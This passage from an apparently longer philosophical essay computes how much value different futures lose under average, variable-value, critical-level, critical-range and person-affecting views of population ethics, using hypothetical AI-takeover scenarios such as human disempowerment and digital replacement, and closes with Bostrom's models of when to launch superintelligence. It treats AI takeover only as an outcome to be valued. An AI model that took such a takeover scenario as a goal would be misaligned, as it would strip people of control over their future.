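The derivation is short. Let our choice produce N people with average welfare Q, and let there be M background lives with average welfare c. The overall average exceeds c by

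$$\frac{NQ + Mc}{N + M} - c = \frac{N(Q - c)}{N + M}$$

The numerator is the value of our N people on a critical-level view with the level set at c. The denominator depends on our choice only through N, so if M is far larger than any N we could bring about, the denominator is practically the same for every option. The numerator then determines both the ranking and the relative sizes of differences in value. A share of value forgone is a ratio of two such differences, so the shares also converge to those on the critical-level view.

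Suppose the universe contains 10^30 background beings with an average welfare of 3. Vast flourishing then adds 10^20 × 7 to the numerator, the small civilization about 9 × 10^12, and disempowerment without death 2.2 × 10^11. Extinction contributes −2 × 10^10, because the 10 billion people who die end up two units below the background average. Digital replacement contributes −10^20, because each of its digital minds is one unit below. The ranking from best to worst is now vast flourishing, small civilization, disempowerment, extinction, digital replacement. The next table compares the shares of value lost under different backgrounds. Its third row uses Tarsney and Thomas's estimate of the number of past mammals and sets the mammals' welfare at zero.

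| Background population | Small civilization | Vast flourishing | Disempowerment | Digital replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18% | 64% | 91% |
| 100 billion past people at 1 | 0% | 10% | 79% | 90% |
| 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals at 0 | 99.9998% | 0% | 99.99999% | 80% |
| 10^30 beings at 3 | 99.9999987% | 0% | 99.99999997% | 114% |

The order can change long before the shares settle. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if a critical-level view with level c ranks X above Y, the average view agrees whenever

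$$M > \frac{N_X V_Y - N_Y V_X}{V_X - V_Y}$$

where V is the critical-level value of each option. For vast flourishing against the small civilization, with c at 3, the threshold is about 286 billion. So a background only a few times larger than the number of humans who have ever lived puts vast flourishing first. With a trillion background beings, however, the small civilization still loses only 35%. Its loss settles at the critical-level figure only when the background is much larger than 10^20.

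These results depend on the level c. If the 10^30 beings had an average welfare of 11, almost every life in vast flourishing would pull the average down. The small civilization would be best again, extinction would come second, and vast flourishing would lose about 92 million times the value at stake. Tarsney and Thomas warn in a 2022 draft of their paper that a large background population can push the average view towards many different critical levels, so their result does not support the total view in particular.

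### How large the background is, and how well it lives

About 10^11 humans have ever lived, and far more animals have. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. The same calculation for vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. Tarsney and Thomas describe these figures as conservative lower bounds.

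We could count a mouse for less than a person. If we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons (humans have about 2,875 times as many as mice), the background shrinks to roughly 10^13 lives, still a thousand times the number of people alive today. If those lives have welfare zero, the small civilization loses 89%, more than digital replacement does. So the small civilization keeps its lead from the first table only if the average leaves out past animals almost entirely, or if their lives went much better than the usual guesses suggest.

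The background population beyond Earth could be much larger, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The whole universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, over 99% of it is background. If the universe is infinite, we may already be at the limit the theorem describes, although it isn't clear how to define the average welfare of infinitely many beings.

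Tarsney and Thomas offer only two speculative hypotheses about the background population's welfare. If it consists mostly of small animals, most of which die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it consists mostly of advanced alien civilizations, the average could be almost anything.

If average welfare were negative, adding bad lives could be an improvement on the average view, as long as they were less bad than the average. Parfit described a hell in which nearly everyone suffers terribly and any children would suffer slightly less. The average view implies that having the children makes things better. Most population ethicists find this absurd, but Mogensen reports a survey he ran with colleagues in which people who weren't philosophers tended to agree with the average view about concrete cases of this kind, though they tended to say in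 the abstract that adding lives not worth living is bad. Mogensen concludes that someone sympathetic to average views could reasonably think human survival desirable even if the lives it leads to are, on average, not worth living.

A background population makes the average view more favourable to arguments from scale, which hold that avoiding extinction matters enormously because so many lives would follow. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with 10^10 people alive today at welfare 1, a possible 10^17 future people at welfare 2, a background at welfare 0 and a 50% risk of catastrophe. With no background, giving up 2% of present welfare is worthwhile on the average view only if it cuts the risk by at least about one percentage point, and a larger future population would hardly change that. With 10^13 background lives, a cut of about 1 in 200,000 is enough, but the importance of survival now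 grows with the size of the background and still not with the size of the future. The average view agrees with its critical-level counterpart only when the background is also much larger than the future population. With 10^20 background lives, a cut of one in a billion is enough.

Past animals alone are enough to make survival very important on the average view, provided future people would be better off than the background population. The full argument from scale needs a background population larger than the future one. Past vertebrates would be numerous enough for a future of 10^17 people. They would outnumber a future of 10^20 lives by only five to one, and for Bostrom's 10^52 lives the argument would have to rely on aliens, which nobody has observed.

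### Variable-value views

Someone who thinks that numbers matter when there are few people, and matter less and less as the population grows, can adopt a view between the total and the average. Greaves gives the standard form of these variable-value views as

$$V = Q \times g(N)$$

where g rises with the number of people, ever more slowly, towards an upper limit. While N is small, g is close to a straight line and V behaves like total welfare. Once g is nearly flat, only the average Q makes much difference. The Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow, because a population with a tiny Q can never be worth more than Q times the limit.

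A simple choice is g(N) = N/(N + k), which reaches half its limit when there are k people. The mixture then gives V = NQ/(N + k), the same value as the average view gives with k background lives at welfare zero. The table shows the shares forgone for three values of k.

| k | Small civilization | Vast flourishing | Disempowerment | Digital replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0% | 18% | 63% | 90% |
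| 10^12 | 40% | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| 10^15 | 99.9% | 0% | 99.995% | 80% |

With k at a billion, every future is large enough for the results to be close to the average view's. With k at 10^15, the ranking matches the total view's. The middle row ranks the futures in an order that neither view produces: vast flourishing, small civilization, digital replacement, disempowerment, extinction. At that setting, the small civilization is big enough for its quality to count for a lot, while the disempowered future, with 110 billion people, is still small enough that its size limits its value. The idea of diminishing value does not determine k, and moving k from 10^9 to 10^15 takes the small civilization from the best of the five futures to a near-total loss.

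Real background populations also affect variable-value views. Tarsney and Thomas prove that these views converge on the same critical-level view as the average view does, but they can't give a general threshold, because g may stay nearly linear up to any population size.

Views of this form also imply the Sadistic Conclusion, since they resemble the average view once the population is large. Greaves describes a diminishing-value theory by Theodore Sider that avoids this. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each a little less weight than the one before. Adding a good life never makes things worse on this theory, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow either. Sider proposed it only to show that this combination is possible. Because the best off count most, the theory favours inequality. If Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20, moving 40 units from Jim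 to Bob so that both have 60 makes the world worse.

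## Critical levels, which extra lives must exceed to add value

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed level α from the welfare of each life before adding the results together. If α is 3, a life at welfare 10 adds 7 to the value of the world, and a life at welfare 2 reduces it by 1, even though the person is glad to be alive.

The 10 billion people alive today exist in all five futures. Their critical level lowers every total by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract the value of extinction. A future's gain over extinction is then

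$$10^{10} \times (e - 1) + n \times (q - \alpha)$$

where e is the welfare of existing people (1 if they die early), n is the number of later lives and q is the welfare of each. With α at 3, the five futures come out as follows.

| Future | Gain from existing people | Gain from later lives | Share of value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast flourishing | 9 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^20 | 0% |
| Small flourishing civilization | 9 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^12 | 99.9999987% |
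| Disempowerment without death | 4 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 | 99.99999997% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Digital replacement | 0 | −10^20 | 114% |

This ranking matches the total view's, except that digital replacement drops from second place to last. The average view's shares of value lost approach these when a huge background population has welfare 3.

### Losing more than 100%

Digital replacement loses more than all the value at stake because it ranks below extinction. Each digital mind falls one unit short of the critical level, while each later life in vast flourishing exceeds it by seven. The two groups are equally large, so digital replacement lies one-seventh of the scale below extinction. Certain extinction is therefore as good as a gamble with a 1 in 8 chance of vast flourishing and a 7 in 8 chance of digital replacement. On the total view, any gamble between those two futures is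 far better than extinction.

The loss scale can represent futures of negative value, but a simple model that Moorhouse and MacAskill use elsewhere in their paper cannot. The model multiplies several factors that each lie between 0 and 1, so the result can never be negative. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, calls this a major mistake because we could easily produce such futures. On a critical-level view, a future can have negative value even if no one suffers.

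The difference in value between vast flourishing and digital replacement is about 8 × 10^20 at every critical level, since both have the same number of people. The level only determines where extinction falls relative to them. For levels below 10, the loss from digital replacement is therefore very nearly

$$\frac{8}{10 - \alpha}$$

The share of value lost is 80% at a critical level of 0, as on the total view, then 100% at 2, 200% at 6 and 800% at 9. It grows without limit as the level approaches 10, because vast flourishing adds less and less value.

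### Moving the level

| Critical level | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Vast flourishing, digital replacement, small civilization, disempowerment, extinction |
| 2 to 5.4 | Vast flourishing, small civilization, disempowerment, extinction, digital replacement |
| 5.4 to 10 | Vast flourishing, small civilization, extinction, disempowerment, digital replacement |
| 10 to 12.09 | Small civilization, extinction, disempowerment, vast flourishing, digital replacement |
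| Above 12.09 | Extinction first |

(Other orders appear very close to 2 and 10, but only within a millionth of a unit.)

The changes at 2 and 10 are abrupt because, across 10^20 lives, even a tiny difference between welfare and the critical level adds up to a large total. At a level of 1.999999, digital replacement still gains about ten times as much over extinction as the small civilization does, but at 2.000001 it is the worst future on the list. Later lives under disempowerment have a welfare of 5, yet that future falls below extinction only at a level of 5.4. This is because the people alive today are each four units better off than if they had died, which makes up for a shortfall of 0.4 in each of ten times as many later lives.

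At a critical level of 11, vast flourishing is worse than extinction, even though everyone in it has an excellent life, because each of its 10^20 later lives falls one unit short of that level. The small civilization is then the best future, disempowerment loses 151% of the value at stake, and digital replacement loses about 830 million times that value. Above 12.09, even the small civilization is worse than extinction, so extinction is the best of the five futures and the measure no longer works.

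### What the critical level is for

Blackorby and Donaldson proposed critical levels in 1984 to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025, *The structure of critical sets*). The total view gives 10^23 later lives with a welfare of 0.1 each ten times the value of the 10^20 lives in vast flourishing. With a critical level of 3, each of those later lives subtracts 2.9 from the total, so adding more of them makes the outcome worse.

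A weaker version of the problem remains, though. Greaves points out that a large enough population with lives just above the critical level is still better than any other population. For example, with a critical level of 3, 10^23 lives at 3.01 are worth 10^21, compared with 7 × 10^20 for vast flourishing. This may not be troubling if a life at 3 is fairly good. But raising the critical level until such lives are clearly good means that more of the lives below it, which count against the world, are good ones.

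Digital replacement is a clear example of that drawback. It differs from extinction only in the 10^20 minds with lives worth living that come afterwards, and on the critical-level view those minds make the outcome worse. On this view, it would even be better if the AI systems instead created 10^18 tormented minds at a welfare of −90, because the result would be −9.3 × 10^19, slightly above the −10^20 of digital replacement. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, which the average view also implies.

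One reply is that the Sadistic Conclusion isn't a further problem for someone who already accepts that adding good lives can make a world worse, as Greaves says many people are willing to do on reflection. Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, argue that a plausible ranking implies the Sadistic Conclusion if and only if it implies that adding good lives can make a world worse. But this equivalence also gives someone who can't accept the torment example a reason to insist that adding good lives never makes a world worse.

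Defenders can also say that every alternative has a comparable flaw. *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000), which introduced the Sadistic Conclusion, proves that any theory based on welfare alone has at least one of three counterintuitive implications if it meets three reasonable conditions. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) finds that, under a mild condition, variable-value views that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply the Sadistic one. The total view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but implies the Repugnant one, so the choice between the total view and a critical-level view depends on which conclusion is harder to believe.

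Two other results make a critical level look less attractive. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, show that many views thought to escape the Repugnant Conclusion still imply some instances of it once the definition allows for people whom the choice doesn't affect. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, observes that a life above the level and a life below it can differ by only a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. If the level is 3, for example, the two lives might have welfare 3.001 and 2.999. Wherever the level is set, enough lives just above it are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough lives just below it are worse than any population of awful ones.

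### How many lives is a digital mind?

The critical level is subtracted from the welfare of each life, so the value of a population depends on how many lives share its total welfare. With a critical level of 3, one digital mind with a welfare of 100 adds 97, while a hundred minds with a welfare of 1 each add −2 apiece, or −200 in all. On the total view, both cases add 100.

Suppose that each pair of minds in digital replacement is actually living a single life with a welfare of 4. Total welfare is unchanged, but there are only 5 × 10^19 lives, and each now exceeds the critical level by one unit. The future moves up from last place to second, and its loss falls from 114% to 93%. Counting one life as several can also lower a future's ranking. If each later life in vast flourishing were actually four lives, each with a welfare of 2.5, vast flourishing would fall below even digital replacement.

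Human lives are rarely hard to count. But people can pause, copy and restart software, so if programs have welfare at all, it isn't obvious when one life ends and another begins.

A happy life can also fall below the critical level because it is short. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital beings that run to perform a single task and then shut down, and note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on a critical-level view. Suppose an 80-year life has a welfare of 10, which builds up evenly. A being who is just as happy at every moment would need 24 years to reach the critical level of 3. If it ran for one year, its welfare would be 0.125, and its existence would lower the value of the world by 2.875.

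### Thornley's argument from identity between lives

In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley argues that questions about where one life ends and another begins count against critical levels. In his main example, a machine replaces some of Emile's cells with those of Leah, a person who has never existed. At setting 0 nothing changes, and at setting 1,000 the person who walks out is entirely Leah. Emile enters after a stretch of life worth 5, and whoever comes out lives a further stretch worth 4. Emile could instead stay out of the machine and have a life worth 6 or 8.

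Thornley sets the critical level at 4, so each life contributes its worth minus 4. If the person who comes out is still living Emile's life, there is one life worth 9. It contributes 5, which is better than the 4 from the life worth 8. If a new life has begun, there are two lives, worth 5 and 4. They contribute 1 and 0, which is worse than the 2 from the life worth 6. So if there is always a definite answer about whether the life is the same, then at some setting, replacing a few more cells must change the outcome from better than the life worth 8 to worse than the life worth 6.

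Someone who accepts a critical level can say that a new life is a big difference, so we should expect a big drop in value. Thornley replies that it's hard to believe identity matters so much when a few severed synapses and missing memories can determine it.

The drop disappears if the deduction for adding a new person grows gradually with the share of Leah in the person who walks out. But then the value of creating someone can depend on how closely they resemble a person who died long ago. Suppose a scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun whose life would be worth 9 or an entirely new person whose life would be worth 10. The new person contributes 6 after the full deduction of 4. The duplicate contributes more only if its deduction is below 3, which depends on how closely its memories and desires match Tutankhamun's. This is awkward for critical-level views, because one of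 their attractions was that the value of creating someone seemed not to depend on facts about ancient Egyptians.

A third response is that a life that has ended can't be restarted, just as lighting a new fire where one went out doesn't bring back the old one. The duplicate therefore always has a new life. But suppose a person has a wonderful life during which their brain and body frequently blink out of existence for a moment. On this account, each blink ends one life and starts another, and the full critical level is subtracted from the value of each short life. With enough blinks, a population of such people is worse than any population of awful lives.

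Critical levels cause problems when people can split, on any account of personal identity. Suppose a person divides into two people, each continuous with the original, and both enjoy a stretch of life worth 1 before dividing again. If we subtract a critical level of 4 even once per division, each division makes the world worse, although everyone involved has a good life. If we subtract nothing for divisions, enough barely good branches can outweigh any population of wonderful lives, which is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion.

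Thornley concedes that current technology allows none of this. Software, though, can blink by being paused and split by being copied. If a digital mind with a life worth 10 pauses three times, at equal intervals, then on the fire account it lives four lives worth 2.5 each. With a critical level of 3, its contribution falls from 7 to −2, even if the mind never notices the pauses. The fire account therefore seems much less attractive for digital minds than for humans.

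A critical level could apply to each year of life instead of each life, so that pauses wouldn't matter. But then giving someone another mildly happy year could make the world worse. Thornley rejects a related idea, which subtracts the critical level when calculating a person's own welfare, because it implies you would be better off dying now than living through a moderately good moment.

The critical level also affects how important it is to prevent extinction. In Thornley's example, humanity has a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise has 10^16 future people with an average welfare of 10. A donor can cut the risk to 9.9% or raise the average to 10.01. (Thornley's text says 9.99%, but the calculation uses 9.9%, and the example works only with that figure.) On the total view, cutting the risk is better, with an expected value of 9.01 × 10^16 compared with 9.009 × 10^16. With a critical level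 of 4, raising the average is better, with 5.409 × 10^16 compared with 5.406 × 10^16. The ranking changes because the critical level reduces the value of an added life at welfare 10 from 10 to 6, but doesn't change the value of the extra 0.01 of welfare.

### Critical ranges

Any single critical level is hard to justify. The philosopher John Broome made this criticism in 1992, and Blackorby and Donaldson responded by replacing the level with an interval. An interval fits an intuition Broome describes, that adding a person is very often neither good nor bad, not just at one exact level of welfare.

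On a critical-range view, adding a life within the range is "neither good nor bad" in the sense that the new world is incomparable with the old one, so it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. The two worlds can't be equally good. If adding someone at welfare 2 and adding the same person at welfare 5 each left the world exactly as good as before, the two additions would be equally good, yet 5 is clearly better. Greaves credits this argument to Broome.

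Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) give the approach a more formal basis in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* They combine a theory of choice under risk in which some prospects are incomparable with a principle that connects the social ranking to what is better for individuals, and derive views with a set of critical levels.

On a critical-range view, one future is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. Each future's gain over extinction changes linearly with the level, so we can compare the five futures by checking only the two ends of the range. The table shows these comparisons for a range from 1 to 6.

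| Future | Gain over extinction at level 1 | Gain over extinction at level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Vast flourishing | 9 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Small flourishing civilization | 1.1 × 10^13 | 6.1 × 10^12 |
| Disempowerment without death | 4.4 × 10^11 | −6 × 10^10 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Digital replacement | 10^20 | −4 × 10^20 |

Vast flourishing is still better than the other four futures, and the small civilization is still better than disempowerment and extinction. Digital replacement becomes incomparable with the small civilization, disempowerment and extinction, and disempowerment becomes incomparable with extinction, so four of the ten pairs are no longer ranked. If the range ended at 5 instead of 6, disempowerment would again be better than extinction, but digital replacement would remain incomparable with the same three futures.

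Some critical-range views start the range at zero, the point where a life becomes worth living. On these views, adding good lives inside the range never makes a world worse, so the main objection to a single critical level has less force against them. They still don't restore any of the four lost rankings.

The ranking can also depend on whether the interval's endpoints count. Bossert and colleagues distinguish critical-band views, on which one future is at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every level in the interval, from critical-range views, on which it is better only if it is ahead at every level. Suppose the interval runs from 2 to 6, including both ends. Extinction and digital replacement tie at 2, and extinction is ahead at every other level. Extinction is therefore better on the critical-band view, but the two are incomparable on the critical-range view.

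The more serious problem is that lives inside the range can cancel out any amount of good. If 10^21 lives with a welfare of 2 are added to vast flourishing, the result is still far better than extinction at level 1. At level 6, however, the extra lives subtract 4 × 10^21, ten times what vast flourishing had gained. The enlarged future is therefore no longer better than extinction, although nobody in the original population is worse off and all the added people are glad to be alive. Thornley calls this neutrality greedy, and notes that even lives with nothing good or bad in them can have this effect.

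Critical ranges also prevent us from giving each future a single loss figure, because the loss scale requires every pair of prospects to be comparable. We could report the loss at each end of the range, which for digital replacement is 89% at level 1 and 200% at level 6. But we can't tell from these intervals which futures are comparable. If the digital minds had a welfare of 2.5 instead of 2, the losses would run from 83% to 188%. This interval overlaps almost completely with the first, but the future with happier minds is better at every level in the range.

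## Person-affecting views and what happens to people alive now

On person-affecting views, a life that never begins isn't a loss for anyone. One version, presentism, counts only the lives of people who already exist. Another, necessitarianism, counts the lives of everyone who will exist whichever option we choose. Other versions include the asymmetry, which holds that creating someone with a miserable life makes the world worse but creating someone with a happy life doesn't make it better.

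All these versions give the same results for the five futures. Presentism and necessitarianism count only the 10 billion people alive today. The later lives in the other four futures are all worth living, so there are no bad lives to subtract under the asymmetry.

| Future | Total welfare of existing people | Gain over extinction | Share of value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast flourishing | 10^11 | 9 × 10^10 | 0% |
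| Small flourishing civilization | 10^11 | 9 × 10^10 | 0% |
| Disempowerment without death | 5 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 | 56% |
| Digital replacement | 10^10 | 0 | 100% |
| Extinction | 10^10 | 0 | 100% |

The small civilization's score changes the most, from a near-total loss on the total view to no loss, because it differs from vast flourishing only in people who don't exist yet. Among the futures in which AI takes over, disempowerment without death changes the most, from a loss of 99.99999995% to 56%. On the total view, nearly all of its loss comes from the 10^20 lives that never begin. When those lives aren't counted, the only loss is that 10 billion people have a welfare of 5 instead of 10. Digital replacement gets worse, from a loss of 80% to 100%, because everything good about it happens to minds that don't exist yet.

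A presentist should therefore give up guaranteed disempowerment for a gamble between vast flourishing and extinction only if the chance of flourishing is above 44%. On the total view, a chance of 1 in 1.8 billion was enough.

### Disempowerment as a test case

If existing people have a welfare of e under AI control, disempowerment loses (10 − e)/9 of the value at stake. The loss is 89% at a welfare of 2, 22% at 8 and nothing at 10. On this view, permanent loss of control matters only through its effect on people's welfare. Someone who thinks that governing ourselves is part of a good life can include it in e, but must then weigh it against comfort, health and everything else that e includes. If e were 11, disempowerment would be the best of the five futures, and vast flourishing would lose 10%. This case resembles the bloodless takeover with rising human welfare that most respondents to the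 forum poll declined to call doom.

The table also assumes that people alive today reach a welfare of only 10 in vast flourishing, although that civilization can support 10^20 excellent lives. If existing people received all of its 10^21 units of welfare, each would have 10^11. If they received 1% of that, or 10^9 each, disempowerment would lose about 99.9999996% of the value at stake. The small civilization would lose 99.9999991%, although people alive today would have the same welfare in it as the table assumes.

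So disempowerment can be a near-total loss even for someone who gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. This depends on whether an existing person's welfare keeps rising in proportion to their resources. It's hard to see how one person could use galaxies, except by living for an extremely long time or by running many happy copies of themselves at once. A presentist would give weight to the copies only if they counted as the same person rather than as new people.

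Diminishing returns reduce the effect sharply. If every tenfold increase in someone's resources added one unit of welfare, a billionfold increase would raise their welfare from 10 to 19, and disempowerment would lose 78% of the value. If nothing could raise their welfare above 10, the loss would stay at 56%. Many people drawn to person-affecting views probably expect returns to diminish like this, but that is a separate assumption about what makes a life go well.

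### Bad lives and the asymmetry

Presentism has an implication that few people accept. If the minds in digital replacement had a welfare of −2 instead of 2, so that their lives were worse than no life at all, the loss on presentism would still be 100%, because none of those 10^20 minds exists today.

The asymmetry avoids this. In its simplest form, it defines the value of a world as the total welfare of the people who count anyway, plus the welfare of every added life whose welfare is below zero. Digital replacement now has a value of −2 × 10^20 relative to extinction. The gap between extinction and the best future is 9 × 10^10, so the loss is about 2.2 billion times that gap. On the total view, the same change raises the loss only from 80% to 120%.

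The difference comes from the denominator, which is the gap in value between extinction and the best future. On the total view, happy later lives make that gap enormous, and the suffering of the digital minds is a fifth as large. On the asymmetry, the gap is much smaller because only existing people can raise a world above extinction, yet any number of bad later lives can lower its value. Just 45 billion minds at −2, fewer than one in two billion of those in digital replacement, would bring the loss to 200%.

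Vast flourishing has the same problem. If one later life in 100 million has a welfare of −10, the bad lives subtract 10^13 units, about 110 times what existing people gain from survival. The simple formula then ranks the future as much worse than extinction, even though 99.999999% of people born in it have excellent lives. Any large population will probably include some terrible lives, so the formula ranks extinction above almost every realistic future of that size.

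*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) presents a small version of this case. Adam, who stands for the current generation, has a good life whatever happens. We can also create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. The usual motivation for the asymmetry is that a person with a bad life has a complaint against whoever created them, while someone who never exists has no complaint. On that reasoning, we should create none of the three, because Abel would have a complaint if we created them and no one would have a complaint if we didn't.

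Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that only justify doing it. On this view, Eve's and Cain's good lives can't require us to create all three people, but they can make it permissible. That seems a better account of the asymmetry than the simple formula, since most people who see no duty to have happy children don't think the risk of an unhappy child makes all procreation wrong.

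### What the asymmetry requires when options differ

Views that accept the asymmetry differ on two further cases. In the first, creating three people with good lives lowers Adam's welfare from 10 to 9. On a "hard" view we ought not to create them, and on a "soft" view either choice is permissible. In the second, three people with slightly good lives will exist unless we instead create three different people with better lives, which would again lower Adam's welfare. On a "wide" view we ought to create the better-off people if the improvement is large enough. On a "narrow" view we ought not to, because only Adam would have a complaint. The second case matters for long-run choices because, as Parfit argued, most of what we do eventually changes which people are born.

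Thomas works out a view that is both wide and hard, which he thinks is probably the most popular type. It compares two options at a time. Call the people who exist in both options necessary and the rest contingent, and let A be the option with at least as many contingent people. If we divide the contingent people's welfare in proportion to their numbers, the case for A over B is

$$\Delta + c_B (w_A - w_B) + (c_A - c_B) \times \min(0, w_A)$$

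where Δ is the necessary people's gain in total welfare from choosing A, c is the number of contingent people in each option and w is their average welfare. The middle term matches up equal numbers of contingent people and compares how well they live. The last term covers the surplus people in A, who count only if their lives are bad on average. A few terrible lives among many good ones therefore don't make vast flourishing worse than extinction.

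Assuming that no later person exists in more than one of the five futures, the formula gives these results for three of the pairs.

| Comparison | Existing people | Matched later people | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small civilization over vast flourishing | 0 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Vast flourishing over extinction | 9 × 10^10 | 0 | 9 × 10^10 |
| Small civilization over extinction | 9 × 10^10 | 0 | 9 × 10^10 |

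The small civilization beats vast flourishing because 10^12 later people live two units better in it, and the additional people in vast flourishing don't count. In a comparison with extinction, those later people have no counterparts, so their welfare isn't counted. These margins can't be distances on a single scale, because then the small civilization would be further from extinction than vast flourishing is, and the first two margins would add up to the third. We therefore can't say what share of value vast flourishing loses until we choose which comparison to use.

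Sometimes these views don't even put the options in a consistent order. Suppose option X has one person at welfare 10, option Y has that person at 9 and a new person at 10, and option Z has the first person at 10 and the new person at 5. We ought to choose X over Y, because adding people shouldn't make those who exist anyway worse off. We ought to choose Y over Z, because the same two people have 19 units between them instead of 15. Yet between X and Z either choice is permissible, so "ought to choose over" isn't transitive. Thomas suggests borrowing Condorcet methods from voting theory, which select a winner from pairwise comparisons even when those comparisons don't produce a consistent order.

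A view like this might not rank outcomes as better or worse. In a forum discussion, Mogensen tentatively suggested that Thomas was describing a theory of what we are obliged to do. Mogensen finds such theories much more plausible than the claim that creating happy people doesn't make an outcome better. If he is right, the most defensible form of the asymmetry can still guide choices, but it doesn't provide the values needed to calculate the share of value lost.

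Necessitarianism's ranking also depends on which options are available. Suppose we compare only vast flourishing and the small civilization, and 100 billion of the people born later exist in both. Those people count because they exist whichever we choose. Each is two units better off in the small civilization, which is therefore better by 2 × 10^11 units. If we add extinction as a third option, those people no longer count because they would not exist in that option, and the other two futures tie.

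The loss scale always uses extinction as its zero point. If extinction is one of the options, necessitarianism can count only people who would exist even if humanity died out. Including more people requires excluding extinction from the options, and then using a different baseline to measure the loss.

### The asymmetry under uncertainty

In practice, nobody knows exactly which population a choice will produce, so the asymmetry also needs a rule for gambles. Thomas derives one from three principles about when two choices should be treated the same way. In each choice, a person faces a pair of results, one under each of the two options. Under the first principle, we can change which outcome of a coin toss gives a person which pair, as long as the probability of each pair stays the same. Under the second, we can swap people within an outcome, as long as the number who face each pair stays the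 same. Under the third, we can multiply the population, as long as the pattern of interests stays the same.

He shows that, given these principles, a theory's implications for choices without risk fully determine its implications for choices with risk. Under risk, the total view ranks options by expected total welfare, and the average view ranks them by expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people. For the wide, hard view, we replace every number of people and every total in the formula above with its expected value.

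This greatly changes how much risk of a terrible future is acceptable. Imagine a choice between certain extinction and a gamble that leads either to vast flourishing or to digital replacement with minds at −2. Under the simple formula for the asymmetry, extinction is better if the chance of the bad outcome exceeds about 1 in 2 billion. On Thomas's version, the later lives count against the gamble only if their expected total is negative, which happens when the chance of the bad outcome exceeds five in six. Below that, the happy lives in one possible future offset the miserable lives in the other. Someone who adopted the asymmetry because happiness can't make up for another person's misery may find that hard to accept.

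The asymmetry also undercuts the argument for preventing extinction that appeals to the vast number of happy lives the future could contain. Thomas notes that on these views the absence of those lives no longer matters much, and the main reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill about eight billion people. The long-run future can still matter because, as Thomas points out, on many of these views the current generation would have to make sacrifices to make future bad lives fewer or less bad.

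### Bostrom's model for people alive today

If only existing people count, the value of a successful AI transition depends on how much it could do for them, and some of them are close to death. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this perspective to analyse when to launch AI far more capable than humans. He sets aside future generations and digital minds, although much of his earlier work concerned the enormous number of future lives at stake.

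His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, life expectancy rises as long as

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

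which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

This result can also be stated as a share of value lost. On a scale where immediate death is 0 and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is 1, never building superintelligence loses about 97% of the value people could attain, because they get only 40 of the 1,400 years. The two percentages are equal because the loss scale defines a future's value by the gamble one would accept in exchange for it. The world as it is, with no AI catastrophe, therefore ranks close to extinction on this scale.

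Disempowerment without death could be much less bad. If people under AI control lived 700 years, each as good as a year after a successful launch, they would lose only 50% of the value. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and that the tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%.

The table changes one assumption at a time to show which ones affect the threshold, meaning the highest risk of failure at which launching now is still better than never launching. Bostrom uses the 60-year lifespan, the 3% discount rate and the degree of diminishing returns in his analysis. The last two rows are further illustrations.

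| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% |
| Success gives 60 years instead of 1,400 | 33% |
| Future years count for less, at 3% a year | 44% |
| Value rises with remaining years to the power 0.74 | 93% |
| Ordinary medicine gives 200 years without superintelligence | 86% |
| Failure gives 1,400 years as bad as the good years are good | 49% |

The discount rate makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. It has to reflect caring less about later parts of one's own life, since the model already includes the chance of dying before those years arrive. The mild diminishing returns, which Bostrom takes from research on health, change little. But he notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so their actual preferences may be more cautious.

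### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's other models add a third option to launching now and never launching, which is to delay launch while researchers make AI safer, though people keep dying in the meantime. In the simplest of these models, everyone faces a constant risk of death before launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Under Bostrom's formula, the best launch date is nearly nine years away, when the risk is 32% and life expectancy, measured from today, is 774 years. Waiting until the risk is down to 1% would take about 76 years, which is much worse for people alive today because about 85% of them would have died by then.

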